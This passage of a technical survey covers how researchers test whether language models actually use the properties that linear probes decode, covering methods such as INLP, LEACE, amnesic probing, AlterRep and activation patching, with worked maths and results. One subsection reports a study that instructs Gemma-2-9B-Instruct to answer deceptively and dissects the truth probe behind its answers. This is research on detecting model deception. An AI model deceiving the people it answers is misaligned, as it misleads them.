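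They also had no untrained encoder to compare with, so it is hard to tell whether training preserved the useless property, strengthened it or partly removed it. In *What shapes feature representations?*, Hermann and Lampinen (2020) included this baseline in experiments on image networks. They generated pictures in which shape, texture and colour varied independently, and trained each network to name one of the three. Linear probes could decode all three from the upper layers of an untrained network. Training a network made the feature it had to name easier to decode and the other two harder, though probes still decoded those two with above-chance accuracy.

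A score above chance may therefore reflect what remains of a property that training has reduced. This fits Shen and colleagues' speech models, in which speakers were still decodable after fine-tuning for transcription, but speaker identity contributed very little to reconstructing the top layers.

A network may not represent a feature clearly even when the feature is useful for the task. When two features each predicted the label perfectly, Hermann and Lampinen's networks represented one more strongly, and the other sometimes became harder to decode than it had been before training.

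### Why "not needed" is hard to arrange in a language model

The encoders that Ravichander and colleagues used were small, predated the widespread use of transformers, and were trained on one narrow task. A language model has to predict every next word in a huge variety of texts, and almost any property of a text helps predict some of those words. The tense of one verb helps predict the tense of the next, and whether a subject is singular or plural helps predict the form of its verb and later pronouns.

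Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, measured how sensitive the prediction loss is to the directions that probes use, at different points in the training of two Pythia models. They trained linear probes for 12 properties, including part of speech, grammatical relations and types of named entity. They also computed the gradient of the loss with respect to the activations, which shows the directions in which a small change would affect the loss most. They compared how much of the squared gradient lies in a probe's directions with how much lies in random directions. If the probe's directions contain more, the loss is unusually sensitive to them. They subtracted the same measure for a control-task probe and called the result Concept Energy.

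In the larger model, 59 per cent of the measurements across layers and properties were positive during the first 32 training steps, and 90 per cent were positive from step 64 to the end of training at step 143,000. The measurements for one property, how strongly three successive tokens are associated, stayed close to zero throughout. Sensitivity to a direction is weaker evidence than the result of an intervention on the property itself, because the direction may carry other information. But the result makes it unlikely that ordinary grammatical properties are useless to a language model.

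A model can also encode a property that doesn't help predict the next word but helps predict later ones. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, trained small transformers on sequences of ten random symbols followed by ten that repeated the most frequent symbol so far. Probes could decode the most frequent symbol during the random half, even though knowing it doesn't help predict the next symbol there.

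Rofin and colleagues identify two ways a model can come to encode a property it does not need. In pre-caching, later positions read earlier ones through attention, so errors at later positions train the network to prepare information in advance. In circuit sharing, the network applies the same weights at every position, so a computation needed at one position also happens at others. When they blocked both routes during training, the probes did much worse.

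A similar pattern appears in a model trained on the board game Othello. An occupied square counted as useless at a given moment if changing the colour of its piece would leave the legal next moves the same. Linear probes read useful squares more accurately than useless ones, and the gap widened in deeper layers, but they still read the useless squares better than chance. So even if a property doesn't help a transformer at one position, the model may need it at another.

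### Separating what the model learned from what the probe learned

Jin and Rinard (2024), in *Latent Causal Probing*, also built their own training data, but their aim was to find out how much of a probe's success comes from what the language model learned and how much from the probe computing the answer itself.

Jin and Rinard trained a transformer with 350 million parameters on a million short programs that steer a robot around a grid. Each example gave the robot's starting position, its final position and the 6 to 10 actions that took it from one to the other, such as "move" and "turn right". The examples never showed the positions in between. Because the rules of the language determine these positions exactly, Jin and Rinard could write down a structural causal model of the data, with the intermediate states as hidden variables. They then probed the transformer for the robot's location,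 its direction and whether it faced a rock.

A capable probe could succeed even if the language model stored only the list of actions, because the probe could trace the route from that list itself. Jin and Rinard therefore trained a second probe on the same representations, with labels from an imaginary world in which the actions had exchanged meanings. In that world, "turn right" makes the robot turn left, "turn left" makes it move forward and "move" makes it turn right. If the robot faces north and the action is "turn right", the first probe should output "east" and the second "west". If the representations held only the names of the actions, the two sets of labels should be equally easy to learn.

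The argument can be put more exactly. Let acc(M, N) be the probe's accuracy when the language model learned from world M and the probe's labels come from world N. The contribution of the language model's training is

acc(M, M) − acc(M′, M)

where M is the real world and M′ the altered one. Measuring this would require a second language model trained on M′. Jin and Rinard instead measure

acc(M, M) − acc(M, M′)

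which needs only a second probe. This difference cannot exceed the first one as long as acc(M, M′) is at least as high as acc(M′, M). They argue that this holds because the two worlds differ only in which name goes with which movement.

The difference was positive for linear probes and for MLPs with one or two hidden layers, but its size was less predictable. For states after 6 to 10 actions, which sometimes appeared in the training data as final positions, the largest probe was about 51 per cent accurate and the difference was about 15 points. For states after fewer or more actions, which never appeared in the training data as final positions, the same probe was about 58 per cent accurate but the difference was only about 7 points, so ranking the two groups by raw accuracy would have given the wrong order.

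The difference is only a lower limit on the language model's contribution, so the remaining 51 points in the second case should not all be attributed to the probe. The difference also depends on which imaginary world is used. When Jin and Rinard swapped only left and right, it was close to zero, because the robot's mirrored route usually produced very similar labels.

Their result concerns what the model learned, not whether it uses that information. Information that the robot is one square short of its goal would help the model predict "move", but they did not alter the represented position to see whether the prediction changed. The method is also hard to apply to grammar because it needs an alternative world, and, as they point out, it is unclear what English text would look like if "dog" were an adverb.

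### Transformers with known ground truth

*Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (Sharma, Dawes and Raval, 2026) directly tested whether small transformers trained on nested brackets, such as "([{}])", use information that can be decoded from them. To choose the right closing bracket, a model must find the most recent bracket still open, but it doesn't need to know the depth, which is the number of open brackets.

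In four models with 20 to 40 types of bracket, linear probes explained between 71 and 89 per cent of the variation in nesting depth. Removing the probes' directions did not reduce the models' accuracy at closing distant brackets, which was above 99.8 per cent. Blocking attention from the closing position to the matching open bracket lowered accuracy by 96.7 percentage points, compared with 1.4 points for blocking attention to a random position.

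Depth was therefore decodable and unnecessary for this choice, but the model may still have used it. The training strings could end only at depth zero and had to close a bracket at the maximum depth, so depth helps predict what kind of symbol comes next. The probes also read the last layer's output, after the model has located the matching bracket. When Sharma and colleagues removed eight dimensions aligned with their probes from the vectors that determine attention, the share of attention on the matching bracket fell by 0.78. They conclude that the attention mechanism probably uses the decodable directions.

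The opposite mistake, overlooking a feature that the model does use, is also possible. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024) reports on networks trained to compute several features at once. Even after the networks had learned all the features, their representations were biased towards some of them, depending on how complex each feature was and how early it was learned. *Representation biases* (2025) warns that a feature that matters to a system's behaviour may therefore be hard to detect without already knowing what to look for.

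Even when a model needs a property, a probe can decode it accurately using directions that have little effect on the model's predictions. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, studied a transformer that predicts symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor has to track how likely each state is, given the symbols so far. An ordinary linear regression probe recovered these probabilities with a mean squared error of 0.00009. Emneby and colleagues then shifted the activations along the probe's directions to represent different probabilities, and compared the model's predictions with those the new probabilities imply. The predictions barely moved, and their error was 0.214. A probe trained with ridge regression, which penalises large weights, recovered the probabilities less accurately, with an error of 0.004, but the prediction error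 after the shift fell to 0.002.

The reason lies in how regression sets its weights. Along each principal direction of the activations,

weight = covariance with the property / (variance + λ/n)

where n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of the penalty, which is zero in ordinary regression. Suppose that one direction has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the property, while another has a variance of 0.0001 and a covariance of 0.001. Ordinary regression gives them weights of 0.5 and 10, so the almost motionless direction dominates the probe. If λ/n is 0.1, the weights become about 0.45 and 0.01.

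Emneby and colleagues found the same problem in Llama-2-7B, with probes for the birth years of named people. Swapping one person's value for another's along the ordinary probe's direction had no more effect on the predicted decade than making no swap, whereas swapping along the best ridge probe's direction roughly halved the error. They recommend choosing the ridge penalty λ by the effect of such interventions instead of by the probe's accuracy.

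## Removing a property from the representation and watching the model

Harding's use criterion requires an intervention, such as removing a property from the representation. If the model uses the property, removing it should worsen the predictions that depend on it. If the subject's number is removed at one layer and the model still writes "are" after "The keys to the cabinet" as reliably as before, it probably didn't need the number at that layer.

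The hard part is removing only the property, because nobody knows exactly how a model stores it. Researchers usually use probes to find what to remove, so the weaknesses of probes can also affect the experiment.

### Nullspace projection

A linear probe for a two-way property can only be using the part of the representation x that lies along its list of weights, θ. Ravfogel, Elazar and colleagues (2020) delete this part in *Null It Out*. For a single list of weights, the operation is

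x′ = Px, where P = I − θθᵀ / ‖θ‖²

and I is the identity matrix, which leaves a vector unchanged. Suppose θ = (3, 4) and x = (2, 1). The probe's score, before the constant, is 3 × 2 + 4 × 1 = 10, and ‖θ‖² is 25. The projection subtracts 10/25 of θ, or (1.2, 1.6), which leaves (0.8, −0.6). The new score is 2.4 − 2.4 = 0. The same happens to every vector, so the probe gives the same answer each time. The vectors with a score of zero make up the probe's nullspace.

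A new probe may still find the property along another direction, so Ravfogel and colleagues repeat the operation. Their method, iterative nullspace projection (INLP), has four steps:

1. Train a linear probe on the representations.
2. Project the representations onto the probe's nullspace.
3. Train a new probe on the projected representations.
4. Repeat until no probe does better than always guessing the most common class.

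"Null It Out" tested INLP on word embeddings where a linear classifier could perfectly separate male-associated words from female-associated ones. After 35 rounds of INLP, the linear classifier's accuracy was 49.3 per cent. A small nonlinear network still reached 85.0 per cent, as expected, because INLP removes only the information that linear probes can detect.

### Equal means and LEACE

Thirty-five directions are a lot to remove for a two-way distinction. *LEACE* (2023) proves that no linear probe can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean representation. Equal means are sufficient because, when the loss function is convex, as the usual cross-entropy loss is, a linear probe's average loss on a class is at least its loss on that class's mean vector. If all the classes have the same mean, the probe can do no better than if it received that one vector every time,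 and it would then make the same guess every time.

An eraser therefore only has to make the class means equal. *Better Hit the Nail on the Head than Beat around the Bush* (2022) does this with mean projection, which projects out the difference between two class means. When used to remove gender from word embeddings, one such projection protected against linear classifiers about as well as 35 rounds of INLP and changed the nearest neighbours of fewer words.

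The LEACE method makes the class means equal with the smallest possible average change to the vectors:

r(x) = x − W⁺QW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean of all the vectors. The matrix W rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction, Q keeps only the directions that covary with the property, and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. LEACE subtracts the result from x. For a property with two values, this removes at most one direction (*Erasing the Wrong Thing*, 2026).

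The guarantee covers convex losses but not every way of scoring a probe. In the earlier example, where z = a XOR b, both classes have the mean (0.5, 0.5), so LEACE would change nothing, but a linear classifier can get three of the four combinations right. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* similarly warns that a linear score can rank examples better than chance, as measured by AUROC, even when the class means are equal.

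### Amnesic probing

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test which properties BERT needs to predict words. They took the vector for each word from BERT's last layer, erased a property from it, and passed the result to the component that predicts the word. They tested six properties: coarse parts of speech, fine parts of speech, dependency labels, named-entity labels (such as person or place), whether a word begins a phrase, and whether it ends one. To guide the erasure, they trained probes on 100,000 words of annotated English text.

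Any large change to a representation may harm a model, so "Amnesic Probing" first compares removing the property with removing the same number of random directions. If the random removal does as much harm, the paper concludes that there is no evidence the model uses the property. A second control checks whether INLP removed other information along with the property. It attaches a code for the property's correct value to each erased vector and retrains the subsequent layers. If accuracy recovers, the loss of the property is enough to explain the damage. The paper calls this a selectivity control, but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's probe selectivity.

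BERT predicted about 94 per cent of words correctly before any removal, since in this version of the experiment it could see the word it had to predict. The other figures, in per cent except for the number of directions, were:

| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy | Word prediction, random directions removed | Word prediction, property removed | Word prediction, property given back |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
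| Dependency label | 738 | 76.0 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 73.8 |
| Fine part of speech | 585 | 89.5 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 92.7 |
| Coarse part of speech | 264 | 92.3 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 97.3 |
| Named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 92.6 | 83.1 | 96.1 |
| Phrase start | 36 | 85.1 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 97.0 |
| Phrase end | 22 | 83.1 | 93.9 | 94.3 | 96.9 |

The result for coarse parts of speech is convincing. Removing them lowered accuracy by 32 points, removing the same number of random directions lowered it by less than 5, and giving the tags back to BERT restored it fully. The result for dependency labels is much weaker, because INLP had deleted nearly all 768 dimensions of BERT's vectors and random removal was almost as destructive.

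Probes could tell where phrases begin with 85 per cent accuracy, against 59 per cent for always guessing the most common answer, but removing this information did not harm the model's performance. Across the six properties, the rank correlation between probe accuracy and the importance of the property was about 0.09 (p = 0.871). Elazar and colleagues conclude that a high probe score does not mean that later parts of the network use the property. The phrase-boundary result is better evidence for this than the correlation, because six properties are too few to rule out even a fairly strong relationship. INLP also removed very different numbers of directions for different properties, so Elazar and colleagues avoid ranking the properties by importance.

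They repeated the experiment with the target word hidden, as in BERT's training. BERT got 57 per cent of words right. Removing coarse parts of speech lowered this to 33 per cent, while random removal left it at 55. For dependency labels, both kinds of removal gave an accuracy of 4.7 per cent, so by their rule there was no evidence that BERT used them.

Removing part-of-speech information reduced BERT's accuracy much more for some word classes than for others. Accuracy fell from 78 to 4 per cent on conjunctions and from 82 to 17 per cent on determiners such as "the", but only from 43 to 34 per cent on nouns. BERT often replaced a grammatical word with a content word, for instance "and" with "rotate" and "of" with "say". Harding's criterion requires this sort of specific failure, which a fall in overall accuracy would not have revealed.

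Elazar and colleagues also erased properties from earlier layers. When the target word was hidden, removing coarse parts of speech reduced accuracy most around layer 3 and at layer 12, though probes could predict them accurately only towards the last layers. Removing phrase boundaries from some middle layers did reduce accuracy, so BERT may use them before the last layer.

### The same experiment with more precise erasers

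INLP needed 264 directions to erase 12 part-of-speech tags, and it may have erased other information too. *LEACE* repeats the experiment one layer at a time, with visible target words and 18 tags. Twenty rounds of INLP removed 360 dimensions, yet a probe could still predict the tags better than by always guessing the most common one. LEACE removed 17 dimensions. The layer that seemed to matter most also depended on the erasure method. INLP did the most harm at layer 6, whereas LEACE did little before layer 8 and the most at layer 11.

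*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025) compares INLP, mean projection and LEACE on Elazar and colleagues' two controls. Removing random directions harmed the model more than INLP did in two of three cases, but never more than mean projection or LEACE did. When the model was given the correct values of the removed property, its accuracy also recovered better after mean projection or LEACE than after INLP.

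Because LEACE removes so little, researchers can apply it at every layer of a model, which *LEACE* calls concept scrubbing. They erase the property at the first layer, pass the altered vectors to the next layer, and fit a new eraser to that layer's output, continuing through the model. *LEACE* used this procedure to remove parts of speech from seven language models and measured how many bits each then needed to predict a byte of text. Llama 7B rose from 0.69 to 1.73 bits, and Pythia 12B from 0.62 to 3.20. Random erasure made almost no difference to either model.

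Another eraser, SAL, also makes the class means equal but doesn't minimise the change to the vectors. It raised Llama's figure to 3.24 bits, so an experiment that used only SAL would have overestimated how much the model relies on parts of speech. LEACE may overestimate it too. A predictor that ignores context and uses only token frequencies would need 2.66 bits on Pythia's test text, fewer than Pythia 12B needed after scrubbing. A model that lacked only parts of speech could still have used token frequencies, so some of the loss probably comes from giving the later layers vectors unlike any in their training. Hase and colleagues raised the same objection to deleting words from texts.

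### A task that needs the property

Predicting words in general draws on many properties, so it's hard to know how much removing one of them should hurt a model's performance. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (Lasri, Pimentel and colleagues, 2022) instead uses a task that a model can't solve without grammatical number. BERT had to choose between two forms of a hidden verb in sentences from Wikipedia, such as "goes" and "go" after "The boy that holds the keys". BERT was already known to do this well, so it must use number, and the experiment could focus on finding which encoding of number it uses.

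Researchers trained separate linear probes on nouns, visible verbs, hidden verbs and a mixture of these, then used INLP to erase number at either the subject or the verb. Erasing the subject's number harmed the model's number agreement up to layer 8. Erasing number at the hidden verb's position harmed it only after layer 9. This is what we would expect if number information passes from the subject to the verb in the earlier layers and has arrived by layer 9.

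The choice of directions mattered as much as the choice of layer. Removing the verb directions from a noun did no harm, and neither did removing the noun directions from a verb. BERT therefore stores number differently in nouns and verbs. These results are also a control, because they show that INLP was not simply damaging any vector it was applied to. Probes trained on the mixture could predict number almost perfectly from nouns and visible verbs, but removing their directions at the hidden verb had little effect, so BERT didn't rely on that encoding there.

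Lasri and colleagues also blocked attention between words. Accuracy fell by about 10 points when they prevented the verb's position from attending directly to the subject, and by up to 40 points when they prevented every word from doing so. Much of the information about grammatical number therefore reaches the verb through other words, and blocking only the direct route would have underestimated how much the verb depends on the subject.

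### When removal hits the wrong target

INLP assumes that the directions a probe uses encode only the target property. Kumar, Tan and Sharma (2022), in *Probing Classifiers are Unreliable for Concept Removal and Detection*, prove that this can fail even when the representation keeps the target property and other features in separate activations, and the target's activations alone are enough for perfect accuracy. The probe may still put weight on the other features' activations.

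This happens because standard training favours a wide margin, the distance between the probe's boundary and the nearest examples. Suppose the first of two activations is positive for plural subjects and the second is positive for the past tense. There are four equally common kinds of sentence:

| Sentence | Original vector | After one projection | After two projections |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plural, past | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
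| Plural, present | (3, −1) | (2, −2) | (0, 0) |
| Singular, present | (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |
| Singular, past | (−3, 1) | (−2, 2) | (0, 0) |

A probe for number that reads only the first activation is always right, with a margin of 1. A probe that weights both activations equally is also always right, with a larger margin of 1.41, so training selects it. Tense is uncorrelated with number across the four sentences, but it matches number in the two sentences closest to the boundary.

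Projecting out the second probe's direction leaves number readable in two of the sentences and removes tense information from the other two. A model that uses only tense would then make mistakes, and a researcher might take those mistakes as evidence that the model uses number. Another round of INLP removes everything.

Kumar and colleagues found similar damage on real and synthetic data. The more strongly the target property correlated with the model's main task, the more task-relevant information INLP removed, until the model performed no better than chance. This happened even to classifiers that had not used the target property. Kumar and colleagues conclude that amnesic probing is flawed because it depends on having a good probe for the property.

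Elazar and colleagues' second control would detect the problem in this example, because giving the model back the subject's number would not restore the tense. A different eraser, mean projection, would avoid the problem. The mean vector is (2, 0) for plural subjects and (−2, 0) for singular ones, so mean projection deletes only the first activation and leaves tense intact. But this works only because number and tense are uncorrelated here. If most plural subjects appeared in past-tense sentences, the class means would also differ in tense, and mean projection would remove some of the tense information too.

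### Redundant copies

The opposite mistake is to remove too little. Many experiments delete only the single direction a probe found, then treat a small effect as a sign that the model doesn't use the property. *Refit the Probe* shows with a simple example why this is unsafe. Suppose a binary property y is stored twice, so that h = (y, y), and the probe reads the first copy. Deleting its direction gives h′ = (0, y). The old probe no longer works, but a new one can read y from the second activation.

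Suppose two activations both encode a property y, and an experiment removes y from only the first. If the model uses the first activation, its performance collapses even though y is still available in the second. If it uses the second, its performance doesn't change, even though it may depend on y completely. A collapse shows that the model relied on the removed copy, but neither result shows whether it could perform the task without y.

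The paper tests whether the information remains after the deletion by training a new probe. In a small transformer that tracked how deeply brackets were nested, probe accuracy was 1.000 both before and after the deletion. In a small Mamba model, which processes text with a recurrent state instead of attention, the accuracy of a probe for whether a count was odd or even went from 0.987 to 0.988. Sharma and colleagues found, by removing probe directions, that nesting depth was unnecessary for closing brackets. That finding would need the same check.

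The paper then used INLP to remove many directions from two pretrained models that it had fine-tuned to track odd and even counts. It measured the relative loss:

(accuracy before − accuracy after) / (accuracy before − chance)

The loss was 0.71 for Pythia-160M and 0.89 for Mamba-130M. Removing the same number of random directions caused a loss of less than 0.03. With chance accuracy at 50 per cent, a loss of 0.71 would lower a perfect model's accuracy to 64.5 per cent. Deleting only one direction had suggested that the models hardly needed this information.

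The erasure was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs on pretrained models reached chance within the limit of 256 directions, so complete erasure might have done more damage. On the bracket task, removing 256 random directions also badly damaged Pythia's performance, which made the comparison much less clear.

*LEACE* proves, however, that removing a single well-chosen direction is always enough to defeat linear probes for a two-way property. In the example of h = (y, y), mean projection would delete both copies at once. But the direction that a probe finds is not necessarily the right one to remove.

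### Taking a truth probe apart

A probe's direction may also combine information that the model uses with information that it doesn't. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two with a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large dictionary. Many features are easier to interpret than individual activations because each tends to be active in similar contexts.

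Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe that separates true from false statements in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct. They gave the model factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and recorded whether it answered "True" or "False". They then ranked 16,384 features by how closely each feature's direction aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's choice between the two answers was to small changes in the feature. The top 100 features in each ranking had only 12 in common, though that is far more than the 0.6 expected by chance.

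To remove a set of features, they subtracted each feature's contribution from the activation vector and let the model continue. Each set in this comparison has 16 features:

| Features removed | Answers that changed | Relative shift in the probe's score |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen by alignment and typical activation | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Most aligned with the probe | 6.1% | 0.16 |
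| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% | 0.06 |
| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features most aligned with the probe changed the probe's score three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed half as many answers. Alignment was a poor guide partly because it ignores how active a feature is. When Tiwari and colleagues accounted for activity, they found a set with nearly three times the effect. Only 3 of the 16 features in that set were among the 16 most aligned.

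Removing the probe's whole direction did change 18.1 per cent of answers. That figure would understate how much the model depends on truth if the model stores truth redundantly, as the models in *Refit the Probe* stored their counts. Removing features also did not make the model honest. Removing those high in both rankings changed 90 answers, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and lowered accuracy from 40 to 33 per cent. The results come mainly from one layer of one model.

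*Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models* (Solinsky and Pakhomov, 2026) applied a similar approach to grammatical number in Pythia-70M. Removing certain features from a plural subject made the model produce singular verbs. Only some of the features that marked plural nouns affected the verb, so here too a probe could read information that made no difference to the behaviour under study. Results were similar in two larger models.

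The features for singular nouns had less effect. Solinsky and Pakhomov suggest that the model marks only the plural and treats its absence as singular. If so, removing number makes a plural subject look singular instead of leaving the model uncertain between "is" and "are", and a singular subject may hardly change. An experimenter who tested only singular subjects could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use number.

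### What linear erasure leaves behind

Even a perfect linear eraser may leave a property in a nonlinear form that later layers can recover. In the XOR example, the next layer could still compute and use the property after LEACE. Elazar and colleagues saw signs of this in BERT. With the target word visible, they erased coarse parts of speech from one of the first seven layers, then trained probes on the layers above. These probes were only 6 to 13 points less accurate than they were without the erasure.

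A null result is more informative at the last layer, because the component that predicts the word reads the vector linearly and has little opportunity to decode nonlinearly encoded information. This strengthens Elazar and colleagues' finding that BERT doesn't use phrase boundaries there. Earlier in a network, concept scrubbing erases the property at the input to every layer, which makes it harder to recover, but each layer could still compute the property internally and use it before the next erasure.

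Attempts to erase nonlinear information have had limited success. One approach trains the representation against a nonlinear classifier, but a different classifier may then find information the first one missed. This happened when Ravichander and colleagues tried to make their model discard the letter c. Kernel methods extend linear erasure to particular kinds of nonlinear function, but *LEACE* reports that an eraser fitted for one kernel doesn't protect well against others.

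Saillenfest (2026), in *MUtE*, still describes general erasure as an open problem, and notes that existing methods often destroy useful information and need a lot of computation. His own method tries to give all the classes the same distribution, a much stronger condition than giving them the same mean. It must first predict each vector's class, and it applies the wrong transformation whenever the prediction is wrong, so the distributions can't match exactly.

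*LEACE* conjectures that no practical method can remove a property from a representation so that no nonlinear decoder can recover it, without damaging the rest of the representation, unless researchers know in detail how the data arose. In the worst case, the representation could hold the property in encrypted form, and removing it would require breaking the encryption. A trained network is unlikely to encrypt anything, but the possibility shows why testing more decoders can't guarantee that a property is gone.

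*Refit the Probe* found one run in which this uncertainty matters. In a four-layer Mamba model trained to track odd and even counts, INLP removed 23 directions. A new linear probe then scored 0.514, close to the 0.5 expected from guessing, but the model's accuracy on the task didn't fall.

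## Changing a property's value inside the model

When a researcher erases a property, it is unclear what the model should do without it. Without the subject's number, a model might give "is" and "are" similar probabilities or, as Solinsky and Pakhomov suspect of Pythia, default to the singular. Replacing the property's value allows a more specific prediction, because a model that uses number should switch from "are" to "is" when a researcher changes plural to singular. Accidental damage can easily make a model worse at choosing verbs, but it is much less likely to produce the opposite verb for both singular and plural subjects.

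### Correcting a model's mistakes

In an early replacement experiment, reported in *Under the Hood*, Giulianelli, Harding and colleagues (2018) tried to repair a model's errors. They studied a two-layer LSTM language model on sentences with at least three words between subject and verb. They used 41 natural sentences and nine nonsense variants of each, made by replacing the content words with random words of the same grammatical type. The model passed if it gave the correct verb form a higher probability than the incorrect one.

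Probes suggested where the errors began. In sentences where the model went on to prefer the wrong verb, probes were already less accurate at the subject, before any misleading noun had appeared. Giulianelli and colleagues therefore paused the model just after the subject, applied a number probe to its activations, and changed the activations slightly to reduce the probe's error:

h′ = h − η ∂L/∂h

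Here h is the activation vector, L is the probe's error measured against the correct number, and η is the step size (0.5 in this experiment). The derivative gives the direction in which a small change to h increases the error fastest, so the edit moves h in the opposite direction. For a linear probe, this means moving h along the probe's weights. The model then processed the rest of the sentence as usual.

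The edit raised accuracy from 78.1 to 85.4 per cent on the natural sentences and from 70.7 to 75.6 per cent on the nonsense ones. In "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests", the model had scored the incorrect "suggest" (−5.70) slightly above "suggests" (−5.75). After the edit, "suggest" scored −6.44 and "suggests" −5.69, while the scores of the earlier words hardly changed. The edit also made grammatical number easier to decode at later words, including from parts of the network that Giulianelli and colleagues had not edited.

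The edit relies on the correct answer, so the gain doesn't show that the model could have done better unaided. It is still good evidence that the model uses the encoded information, since moving the activations along a direction irrelevant to the verb would not have corrected the verb. The experiment pushed the model only towards the right answer, and about two thirds of the errors on natural sentences remained. Some of these errors may have arisen later in the sentence, or the edit may have been too small to fix them.

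### Switching between two readings of a sentence

The same technique can change properties more complicated than number. In *What if This Modified That?*, Tucker, Qian and Levy (2021) applied it to grammatical structure, using sentences with two valid readings. In "The woman saw the boy and the dog ___ falling", the missing word is "were" if the woman saw that both were falling, and "was" if the sentence joins two statements, that she saw the boy and that the dog was falling.

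They trained two kinds of probe on BERT. A depth probe predicts how far down each word sits in the sentence's grammatical tree, and a distance probe predicts how many steps in the tree separate two words. They edited BERT's vectors in small steps until the probe's output stopped getting closer to the tree for the chosen reading, then passed the edited vectors to the later layers.

With a three-layer distance probe, editing towards the "were" reading made plural verbs more likely. The effect was significant at several layers, including 6 to 14. From layer 4 to layer 21, this edit favoured plural verbs more than editing towards the "was" reading did. Edits with the depth probe had no consistent effect. Tucker and colleagues concluded that BERT seems to use something like distances in the tree when it predicts words.

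They also tested a version of BERT fine-tuned to answer questions. They gave it sentences such as "The smart women and rich men who were desperate bribed the judge" and asked who was desperate. The answer depends on whether "who were desperate" describes only the men. Probes accurately recovered syntax from the model's representations, and the edited vectors encoded the intended trees, but the edits had small and inconsistent effects on the answers. They suggested that this model might not use the syntax the probes detected, but acknowledged that the result could not prove this.

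In a follow-up, *When Does Syntax Mediate Neural Language Model Performance?*, Tucker, Eisape and colleagues (2022) overturned that suggestion. They pointed out that if BERT stores redundant copies of the tree, an edit guided by the probe may change a copy that the model's later layers don't use. They found signs of this redundancy in BERT's fourth layer. The first half of each vector carried an estimated 2.2 nats of information about a word's depth in the tree (a nat is about 1.4 bits), the second half carried 2.6, and the whole vector carried only 2.7.

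To fix this, they hid a random part of the vector at each training step so that the probe could not depend on a single copy of the information, and called the result a dropout probe. Edits guided by dropout probes did change the question-answering model's answers to fit the chosen reading. Edits with the depth probe now worked in the original BERT too.

Dropout made the probes less accurate at predicting syntax but better guides to what the model used. Emneby and colleagues found the same with ridge regression. These results are also a reason for caution about another null result in the follow-up. In two models fine-tuned for natural language inference, no edit shifted the predictions by more than one percentage point, which Tucker and colleagues took as a sign that the models may not use syntax.

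### Moving a verb into a relative clause

Gradient edits can change a vector in ways that are hard to describe. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (Ravfogel, Prasad and colleagues, 2021) proposed a more controlled linear method, AlterRep. It finds directions with nullspace projection, but reverses the vector's components along those directions instead of removing them.

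They tested it on sentences such as "The skater the officers love ___ happy". The missing verb is outside the relative clause "the officers love", so it should agree with "skater". If BERT mistakenly represented the verb as being inside the clause, it should agree with "officers" instead. AlterRep creates both versions of the verb's representation h:

inside: h⁺ = h_N + α Σ |w·h| w

outside: h⁻ = h_N − α Σ |w·h| w

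Each w is a direction of length 1 that separates words inside relative clauses from words outside them. The product w·h measures how far h extends along w, h_N is what remains of h without these directions, and α sets the strength of the edit. Suppose h measures 2 along one direction and −1 along another, so that the two classifiers disagree about whether the word is inside a relative clause. With α = 4, the values become 8 and 4 in the inside version and −8 and −4 in the outside version, while h_N stays the same. The experiments used eight directions and α = 4.

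If the hypothesis is right, the inside version should cause more agreement errors and the outside version fewer, but only when the two nouns differ in number. If both are plural, the verb is "are" in either case. Neither version should affect sentences without a relative clause. The classifiers were trained only on past-tense sentences, where most English verbs have the same form for singular and plural, so the directions were unlikely to encode number itself.

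In the 12-layer BERT, editing the middle layers had the predicted effects. At layer 7, the inside version raised the probability of an error by 14 percentage points. The outside version lowered it by at most 2 points, within the margin of error, but BERT's error probability was only 8 per cent to begin with. In sentences where BERT had originally preferred the wrong verb, the outside version lowered the error probability by up to 16 points. The edits had no significant effect on sentences with matching nouns or no relative clause, and editing random directions did not produce the predicted pattern.

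Directions learned from one type of relative clause also worked on other types, though less strongly, which suggests that BERT's representation of relative clauses is partly shared across types. Yet probes detected relative clauses accurately at every layer, including those where the edits did not have the predicted effects. Ravfogel and colleagues treat such negative results with caution, because the later layers are nonlinear and might use the information in a form that linear edits don't change.

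Probes can be equally misleading about where in a sentence a model uses information. In 2023, Hanna and colleagues reported that the subject's number can be decoded from BERT's representation of every word in a sentence. They intervened on different words and found that BERT uses this information only at the subject and at the words that agree with it. Existing probing metrics could not distinguish these words from the rest. In "The keys to the cabinet are", a probe may therefore decode "plural" just as well from "to" as from "keys", even though changing the number encoded at "to" would not affect the verb.

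### Borrowing activations from another sentence

The edits so far all depend on a probe. An interchange intervention, also called activation patching, instead takes the new value from another run of the same model. A researcher runs the model on "The keys to the cabinet", saves the vector at one layer for "cabinet", and then runs "The key to the cabinet" with the saved vector in place of the original. If the model now continues with "are", the vector carried something that determines the verb. The prompts differ only in the subject's number, so number is the obvious candidate.

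Swapping the whole vector doesn't show which part of it encodes number, and if the sentences also differed in tense, the swap would change that as well. Distributed alignment search, which Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, trace to earlier work by members of the same group, looks for the part that matters. Applied to agreement, it works as follows:

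1. Write a simple algorithm that the model might be following. Here, the algorithm finds the subject's number, N, and outputs "are" if N is plural and "is" if it is singular.
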